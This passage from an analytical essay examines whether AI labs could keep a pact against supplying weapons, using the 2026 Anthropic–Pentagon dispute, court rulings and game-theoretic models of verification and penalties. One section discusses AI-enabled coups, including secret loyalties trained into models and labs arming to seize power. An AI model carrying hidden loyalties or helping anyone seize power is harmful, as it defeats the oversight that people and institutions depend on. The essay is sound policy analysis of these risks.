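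Whether OpenAI defected therefore depends on what the labs' common position was. OpenAI abandoned it within a day if the position was to keep Claude-style prohibitions in every contract, but might still be keeping to it if the aim was to prevent two uses of AI. The labs had never agreed on a text, so neither could accuse the other of breaking one. A pact would need at least a common contract clause, written before a customer starts negotiating with each lab separately.

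Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials told Axios that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. If that is true, the dispute was largely about who decides how the government uses AI, and it is weaker evidence of what a state would do to get a weapon it badly wanted.

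### Eight replacements

When the dispute began, Claude was the only leading model available on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive, and xAI's Grok did not seem good enough to do everything Claude did. So although the US government could punish Anthropic at once, it could not immediately do without it. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

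The department then looked for alternatives. On 1 May, it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the U.S. Department of War describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and promises to prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

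A lab's refusal disrupts the state less when the state has several suppliers. In February, cutting off Anthropic meant losing the only model on the classified networks. After May, the department could lose any one supplier and still have seven. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that defence officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

The list also includes four companies outside the group of labs that might sign a pact. NVIDIA makes chips, Amazon Web Services and Oracle sell computing power, and Reflection, as Warren points out, had not yet publicly released any AI model. All four would remain free to work for the military under an agreement among Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. How much that matters depends on whether these suppliers can provide a model close to the best.

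It is unclear whether the eight agreements would have broken a pact against arming. Helping commanders choose targets would count as arming under most definitions, but summarising reports for them might not. The announced purposes include combining data and improving soldiers' decisions. Most of the department's AI use may be office work, and one of Axios' sources expected people to use the unclassified tools to make their PowerPoint slides faster. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the labs, said the aim was to "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority".

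The department had not published the contracts, so outsiders couldn't use them to settle the question. Warren asked for the full terms by 20 July, along with answers on whether OpenAI's terms of 1 May were the same as those of 28 February and whether the department had offered anyone narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. A lab that wanted to keep an unwritten common position with its rivals would have needed the same answers. When contracts are secret, each lab can only guess how much its rivals have conceded, and a customer can let each believe that the others have conceded more.

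### Two courts, two rulings

Courts affected how heavily the government could penalise the labs' restraint in this case, but they did not enforce that restraint. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the label under one of the two laws was also illegal. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after announcing the label, which did not fit well with the claim that the company might sabotage its own software.

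On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges mainly disagreed about whether this law requires a hostile motive, as the law in the California case does. The majority did not attribute such a motive to Anthropic, but held that the second law does not require one and that it was enough that Claude might prove unreliable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

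Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found no connection between the label and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. A lab that keeps a pact will also have to refuse contract terms. Under this ruling, the government may therefore penalise a lab for keeping the pact if it can reasonably describe the refusal as a security risk.

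The California ruling limits the penalty without removing it. Its injunction still blocks the broader label and related actions by other agencies, while the Washington ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Even the California court said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The decisions give a lab some protection against the largest values of *P*, but no right to *R*.

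The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the Washington ruling could invite harsher treatment of other disfavoured contractors. It asks, for instance, whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would also count as a supply chain risk. This is a critic's reading of a decision about one company and one set of facts, but a lab deciding whether to refuse a contract would have to consider it.

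On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared in the news by early December.

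### What refusing cost

Anthropic's refusal shows that at least one lab will turn down a military customer under heavy pressure. How much restraint it shows depends on what the refusal cost, and estimates of that vary widely.

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up more than that, several hundred million dollars in revenue, by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The label threatened much greater losses, and Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

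But Amodei also said that the label left the vast majority of customers unaffected, since it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an April appeals court order that noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. The order also called the harm a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, whereas the California court found that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic.

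Despite the label, investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, ten thousand times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares were falling towards the offer price at the time, but that alone does not show that the dispute was the cause. The valuation also does not show what Anthropic would have been worth without the dispute.

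For a lab with mostly civilian customers, the true penalty for refusing may therefore be modest, because some of those customers reward the refusal. A lab that earned most of its income from the government would face a much larger *P* for the same decision, and a young company might not survive long enough to win in court. So a pact would be under the most strain at labs that depend on government work.

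Nobody knows what would have happened if the labs had had a pact. xAI was already willing to supply the state, so the state would still have had one supplier. But the other labs might have held out together for stronger terms, at least until the department found adequate replacements for Claude. The dispute suggests that shared restraint would have given the labs more time and bargaining power, but would not have kept the state from getting AI.

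### Promises to slow down

The labs also made promises about the speed of AI development in 2026. Here the pressure came mainly from rivals.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its long-standing pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals were not bound by the old pledge and could not check Anthropic's own judgement of whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic rewrote the pledge openly once it thought the disadvantages of being the only lab to keep it were too great.

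A promise to pause if the others do would be more stable, at least in a trust dilemma, but the others first have to make the same promise.

In September, two months after the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei tried to start such an exchange with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

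None of these replies promised not to arm, and they differ in how much they commit anyone to. Musk's three words require nothing of xAI, so xAI cannot break them. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down but named no speed, so OpenAI could speed up and still claim to be pacing itself. The commitment to admit evaluators is more definite, because a lab either lets them in or doesn't. It is also the only one of these promises that could produce evidence about whether a lab is keeping the others.

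On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor could find that a company has broken its promises, but the Accord, which Trump called morally binding, is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

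The government behind the Accord was also in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the signatories. Four days earlier, the appeals court had upheld the label that the Pentagon gave the company for refusing a contract term. The president was asking labs to police themselves while his officials penalised one of them for limiting the military's use of its model, so he could hardly be a neutral enforcer of arms restraint. He might still be useful for enforcing promises that do not affect what the government wants to buy, such as audits of a lab's internal controls.

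These promises have too short a history to show whether labs keep them under pressure. The lab that had made one years earlier dropped it after judging that rivals were too close. The September promises required much less, and a lab could keep most of them without giving up any advantage.

### Would a state let a lab arm for itself?

In the Pentagon dispute, the labs argued over what to supply to a government, but a lab might instead build weapons to seize power itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* takes this possibility seriously, along with coups by heads of state and military officials. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers or officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work would remove that check.

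Forethought identifies two dangers besides exclusive access to advanced AI. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or an institution. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a model, and the model would still act on it after other organisations had adopted it.

One objection is that no state would allow a lab to arm itself. A state has an army, and a strong enough army makes arming unprofitable for a lab. The state can also cut off contracts, compel production and arrest people. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this objection. Within three days of a meeting, the US government had moved to punish one of the world's leading AI companies for insisting on two limits in a contract. A lab that openly built its own weapons could expect a much harsher reaction.

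But Anthropic announced its refusal, whereas a lab planning to seize power would keep its plan secret. The state would have to discover the lab's weapons before they were strong enough to use.

The secret loyalty that Forethought describes resembles something the Pentagon claimed to fear. Its case in Washington rested partly on the argument that Anthropic could influence Claude by training it. The judges accepted this argument even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. There was no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything, and the California court rejected the idea that officials seriously suspected it. If training alone gives a developer this power, the same concern applies to every supplier, including the eight that replaced Anthropic. A state learns nothing about hidden behaviour in the models it keeps by excluding the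 lab that publicly states its limits.

Dependence on the labs could also weaken the army that is supposed to deter them. In the four-lab example, deterring a lone lab can take an army with a strength of 75. An army with a strength of 100 would then be enough, but if 40% of that strength came from systems running the rebellious lab's model, the remaining 60 might not be. The Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers reduces this danger, since no single lab could then disable most of the army's AI. But the policy also makes it easier to replace a lab that refuses to build a weapon, so labs have less power to restrain the government by objecting.

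The objection also assumes that the coup would not come from the state. Forethought's scenarios include leaders who already control a government and want to escape its legal limits. A lab that refused to supply them with surveillance or autonomous forces would be one of the remaining obstacles, but a government able to stop any lab from arming could probably override that refusal.

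## Which terms would make an agreement harder to break?

Labs could agree to terms that limit a lab's head start, speed up the discovery of a breach, reduce what a lab gains by cheating, or increase what it loses if caught. In the four-lab example, whose numbers are invented, the pact fails against a bloc of three with a head start above 2.15. It also fails against a lab arming in secret if the others need more than 7 periods to notice. Most of the proposed terms improve one of these limits, but some worsen another.

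### Evaluators inside the labs

The first step in Amodei's September essay would shorten the time it takes to detect a violation. As Holland & Knight describes it, independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get employee-like access to a lab's systems and training processes. They would check that the lab follows its safety rules, report incidents as they happen and assess its models themselves. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic could commit to this step alone, because a lab can admit evaluators without an agreement with its competitors.

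An arms pact would need evaluators with a different brief from those who check for unsafe training, who may have no reason to ask who the customer is and no right to tell the other labs. Much military work is also done on classified systems, which evaluators without a security clearance could not access. In the example, evaluators with a 20% chance of spotting a breach in each period would easily deter cheating if they saw the whole lab, but if they saw only half of it, a lab that wanted to cheat would do so in the other half.

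Amodei's second step would limit the head start. Labs in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a given success rate would have to pass certain tests before its lab developed or deployed it further. The labs might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Such limits slow civilian work too, so each lab gives up more by joining, and they require competitors to coordinate, which may be illegal.

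### What inspectors learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. If inspections reveal too little, a country can cheat, but inspections that reveal enough to rule out cheating may also show a rival what to copy or attack. An agreement needs a level of inspection that avoids both problems, and sometimes none exists. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites this argument but leaves the security risk out of its model.

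Inspecting an AI lab can expose its model weights. To find out whether a lab has trained a model for attacks, an inspector has to run the model and might also want to examine its weights and training data. Each inspector with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. If the same organisation inspects all four labs, a thief who breaks into its systems might reach all four models.

The four-lab example shows how closer inspection can weaken a pact. Suppose leaks from inspections reduce each lab's payoff by *s* per period for as long as the pact lasts. Keeping the pact is then worth 25 − *s* per period, and the chance of discovery has to be at least 15/(9 × (18.75 − *s*)). With no leaks, this is 8.9%, so a light inspection with a 10% chance of finding a breach is enough. A closer inspection with a 15% chance also works if leaks reduce each lab's payoff by 5 per period, since the required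 chance is then 12%. But if they reduce it by 10, the required chance rises to 19% and the closer inspection is no longer enough.

Inspectors could reduce leaks by working only on the lab's own machines and reporting only whether the lab has complied, but rivals would then have to accept that answer without being able to check it.

### Chips that record what they do

Computer chips might give inspectors some of the information they need without revealing the model to anyone. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses AI chips that carry a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could prove what the chip has done or guarantee what it will do. Proof of past use would shorten the time it takes to detect a breach. A guarantee that the chip will not run certain computations would go further and prevent the breach,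 so a lab would gain nothing by attempting it.

Rivals would have to trust the chips. If they did not trust a common design, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie also propose that an international body watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if there were ten and a 0.1% chance if there were one.

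Aarne and Petrie note that someone would have to compromise a large number of chips to train a forbidden model, but might have to compromise only one to extract a powerful model. The scheme is therefore much better at exposing a secret training programme than at preventing the theft of weights.

An appendix to their report uses a simple model to conclude that agreements based on such chips could be stable given reasonable parameters. The model treats actions and outcomes as binary, so it leaves out partial cheating. A pact among labs would also raise difficulties that a treaty between states might not, because labs cannot order chipmakers to add the processor or governments to track every chip. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape the system, but think it could probably still govern the most powerful models. However, a finished cyberweapon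 might need only a few machines. A record of computations also reveals little about their purpose, since a model that searches for a security flaw does much the same work whether its user wants to patch the flaw or exploit it.

### Why verification gets harder over time

Gan asks how long two countries could sustain a verified pause in AI development if one starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day while the leader stays frozen, it catches up in 12 months, so the leader has up to 12 months to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower waits two years before it cheats, it catches up in only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two models has not changed.

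The cost of monitoring determines how long the pause can last. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. When there is less time, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32%. With the paper's monitoring costs, each country has to spend about 10.3 divided by the number of months available. It will spend at most 1.5, its gain from a pause compared with a race.

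| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Do both countries still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring means the pause can last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. A country that needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm can rely on the pause only until month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

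These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind his model, the pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a cheat, so its threat to respond doesn't deter cheating. The model also has no false alarms. Even a penalty that deters most cheating may not prevent it, since a lab that cheated despite a 32% chance of timely discovery would still succeed 68% of the time.

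The results are worse for rivals that are nearly equal, as leading labs may be. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the start. At the paper's baseline cost, no pause between them is possible, but at half that cost one could begin. If the two are level, any secret progress immediately puts the lab that cheats ahead, so a pause can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the pause can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, the pause can never start.

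Labs in an arms pact may have even less time to notice a cheat. The countries Gan considers stop improving their models, but labs that have promised only not to arm would keep improving theirs, and a better general model makes it quicker to build a weapon. In the four-lab example, the others must notice within 3 periods if each secret period adds 0.3 to a cheat's head start, within 2 if it adds 0.6, and within 1 if it adds 1.2. If it adds 2.4, even one period is too slow. Labs could use either of two remedies Gan suggests for states, a detection standard that tightens every year or an expiry date that forces them to renegotiate.

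### A stake that nobody gets back

Labs could also make a breach less attractive by agreeing in advance to lose something if they commit one. *Preplay Losing Contracts* starts with the original prisoner's dilemma. If neither prisoner confesses, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner therefore serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does.

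Now suppose they sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. A prisoner whose partner stays silent would serve six years for confessing and one for staying silent. If the partner confesses, he would serve eleven years for confessing and ten for staying silent. Staying silent is now better in both cases, so neither confesses and neither serves the extra six years. The paper sets the penalty by adding one to the most a player could gain by defecting, which is five years here.

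With three or more players, destroying the penalty can deter defection better than paying it to the victims, because such payments can finance a conspiracy. In one of the paper's examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if they all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if the first defects. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay 10, split equally between the other two. The payoffs after the first player defects are then 6, 10 and 8, so the first player has no reason to defect alone. But the second can pay the first 2 to defect, which leaves each of them with 8 instead of 7. If the contract destroyed the 10 instead, the first two players would have only 11 between them after the defection, compared with 14 if everyone cooperated.

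The paper proves that penalties of this kind make joint cooperation the only strong Nash equilibrium, so no group can gain by defecting together. The proof covers games in which any two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, whatever the others do. Arms pacts don't always meet this condition, because two labs that arm against two unarmed ones can take the whole prize. In another of the paper's examples, a three-player game that is not a prisoner's dilemma, any two players still gain by defecting together under the standard penalty of 2. A penalty slightly above 3 would stop them.

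In the four-lab example, a penalty must therefore exceed the most that any member of any bloc could gain. The table is based on the assumptions that the remaining labs respond together and that a lab loses its stake as soon as it breaks the pact, even if it wins the fight.

| Head start | Stake each lab must put up | Bloc that requires the largest stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.14 | Three labs |
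| 3 | 3.1 | Two labs |
| 4 | 7.7 | One lab |
| 10 | 34.2 | One lab |
| Unlimited | 75 | One lab |

A small stake is enough to protect the pact when the head start from defecting is small. When the head start is large, a lab would have to stake more than the 25 it gets from the pact. A stake also raises the price a government has to pay for a weapon. With a head start of 2.2, a stake of 20 raises the price for a lone lab with no objection to the work from 7.1 to 27.1, which a rich government could still pay.

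Labs could write such a contract by placing cash or shares with a trustee and naming an arbiter to decide whether anyone has armed. The contract would have to let labs arm in response to a breach, or it would penalise the labs that defend the pact. *Preplay Losing Contracts* says that an outside agent must be able to collect what a defector gives up, or at least ensure that no other player keeps it. A pact with a stake is therefore not fully self-enforcing. It depends on a trustee whom neither the labs nor their governments can intimidate, and on property rights, which a lab could ignore if it seized power.

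Each lab might prefer not to sign and to let the others take the risk. The paper's remedy is a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, which makes signing the best choice for every player in its model. In practice, this clause would also let any single lab block the contract.

### Punishment by a future AI

A trustee or a rival may have no power over a lab that wins the race. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that a future superintelligence could punish a lab that won by breaking an agreement. Companies and countries would agree publicly that anyone who gains an advantage this way should lose more than they gained. If the superintelligence broadly shared human values and knew that its makers had broken an agreement to create it, it could punish them or refuse to reward them. Wide publicity would put the principle into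 the system's training data, so the makers would find it hard to hide the principle from the system.

This would change what a lab that cheats successfully can expect after the race ends. In the earlier example, where the contest had a 20% chance of ending in each period, a lab that would take the whole prize if its breach stayed secret was not deterred even when the others would discover the breach after one period. But suppose the lab believes a future AI might punish it, leaving it with 6.25 instead of the whole prize. If the others would notice the breach after one period, a 9% chance of this punishment is enough to deter the lab. The chance has to be 55% if they would need two periods and 89% if they would never notice.

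The proposal needs no inspectors, and Manheim says it requires much less unanimity than other proposals, because it is enough for a rogue developer to worry that its system would take the principle seriously. A developer could build a system that does not, but Manheim replies that this would be even more foolish, because nobody could trust such a system, including its creators. That may persuade a lab that fears losing control, but a lab that arms to seize power would want a system loyal to it alone and might think it could build one. A lab that sells an ordinary weapon to a government may never build a superintelligence. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly.

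### Trading discoveries for restraint

The leader could use rewards instead of threats to keep a laggard in the pact. In the deal that Stafford and Trager model, the leader shares discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. The laggard then gains less by defecting, because it would lose access to future discoveries.

A simple payment would be less reliable than sharing discoveries. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can perfectly observe the other.

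The gap between leader and laggard at which the deal enforces itself depends on the value of small, near-term advances in AI and of winning the race. When those advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When both are valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions the gap can also be too small, presumably because a nearly level laggard has too good a chance of winning.

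One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civil nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although protection by nuclear-armed allies also played a part. Critics worry that the help spread weapons technology. This objection is stronger for AI labs, because a better general model may need little further work to become a weapon.

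In the four-lab example, suppose the labs are equally strong but expect shares of 40, 25, 25 and 10 under the pact. The three poorer labs would gain by attacking the leader with any head start above about 1.15. If the leader shares discoveries that move 10 from its own share to the poorest lab's, the head start they need rises to about 1.71. Sharing therefore makes this pact safer, as long as it doesn't add much to the head start of labs that later break it.

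### Showing that a lab will hold back

Labs in a trust dilemma may need only enough confidence in one another to keep an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It divides costly signals into four kinds, according to when the burden falls on the sender. The examples below apply these ideas to labs.

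| Signal | When the sender pays | What a lab might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Make a public promise that would cost it staff and customers to break |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Close the team that sells to the military |
| Installment costs | Over several years, whatever it does later | Commit to funding an outside inspectorate |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of the cost recoverable later | Build facilities that pay for themselves only through civil work |

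Paying a sunk cost does not show that a lab is honest if an aggressive lab would pay it too. Suppose an aggressive lab secretly hopes to arm and sees a 50% chance of later getting an unlimited head start, which would be worth an extra 75. It would pay up to 37.5 to keep its rivals unarmed until then. An honest lab would pay at most 18.75, which is what it gains from the pact compared with open arming. The aggressive lab would therefore pay any sunk cost that the honest lab would.

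Tying hands penalizes a lab only if it breaks its promise. But *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the penalty has to exceed what whoever made the promise could gain once it has overwhelming power, when a sum that looks enormous today may seem trivial. The same problem would weaken a cash stake. Intentions can also change, because leaders leave or power changes what they want. A lab can get a new chief executive or new investors much faster than most states change their form of government, so a sincere signal may not stay true for long.

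The paper therefore also considers what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible instead of just discouraging it. A lab might run its models only on chips that block certain uses. These guarantees don't depend on the lab's intentions staying the same, but they do require technology that rivals trust. The paper concludes that a credible commitment would be hard to make if everyone were certain that one side was about to gain enormous power. It is easier under realistic uncertainty, because a rival may need only a little more confidence to hold back.

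### Would competition law allow it?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts apply one of two tests. Under the first, some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are automatically illegal if their only purpose is to limit competition. A court that puts a pact in this group is unlikely to accept safety as a defence. Under the second, called the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

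The wording of a pact may decide which antitrust test applies. A promise to slow development together looks like a limit on output, while a promise to fund safety research together, with each lab setting its own pace, looks like a legitimate collaboration. An arms pact is a joint refusal to sell certain work, often to the government, and may be no safer legally. Holland & Knight cites a 1990 Supreme Court case against a group of trial lawyers who jointly refused to represent poor defendants in Washington until the city paid more. Labs that refused to build weapons would not be asking for a higher price, so a court might treat them differently.

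Antitrust law could also obstruct verification. From 1993, American companies relied on official guidelines for exchanging information with competitors. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, an exchange was safe if a third party managed it and combined the data so that nobody could identify an individual company. The data had to be at least three months old, and at least five companies had to take part, none with more than 25% of the market. The Justice Department withdrew this protection in 2023, calling it too permissive.

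Even the old guidelines would have done little to help a pact. Four labs are too few to qualify, and the report could have shown only that some lab had cheated at least three months earlier, not which one. If each period in the four-lab example lasts a month and secret work adds 0.3 to the head start every month, the three-month wait alone uses up all the time the other labs have to respond.

Legal risk also makes the pact less valuable to the labs that keep it. If expected fines and lawsuits cost each of the four labs 2, keeping the pact is worth 23 to each lab instead of 25. The largest head start at which no bloc of labs gains by breaking the pact then falls from 2.15 to about 1.64.

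Labs could avoid part of the antitrust problem by each deciding independently to admit evaluators. Holland & Knight thinks joint limits may need government involvement or a new exemption from Congress, because existing exemptions such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act do not go far enough. Amodei's essay mentions government mediation and antitrust waivers. A government worried about accidents might well grant a waiver for a slowdown, but it would have much less reason to grant one for a pact whose members refuse to build the weapons it wants to buy.
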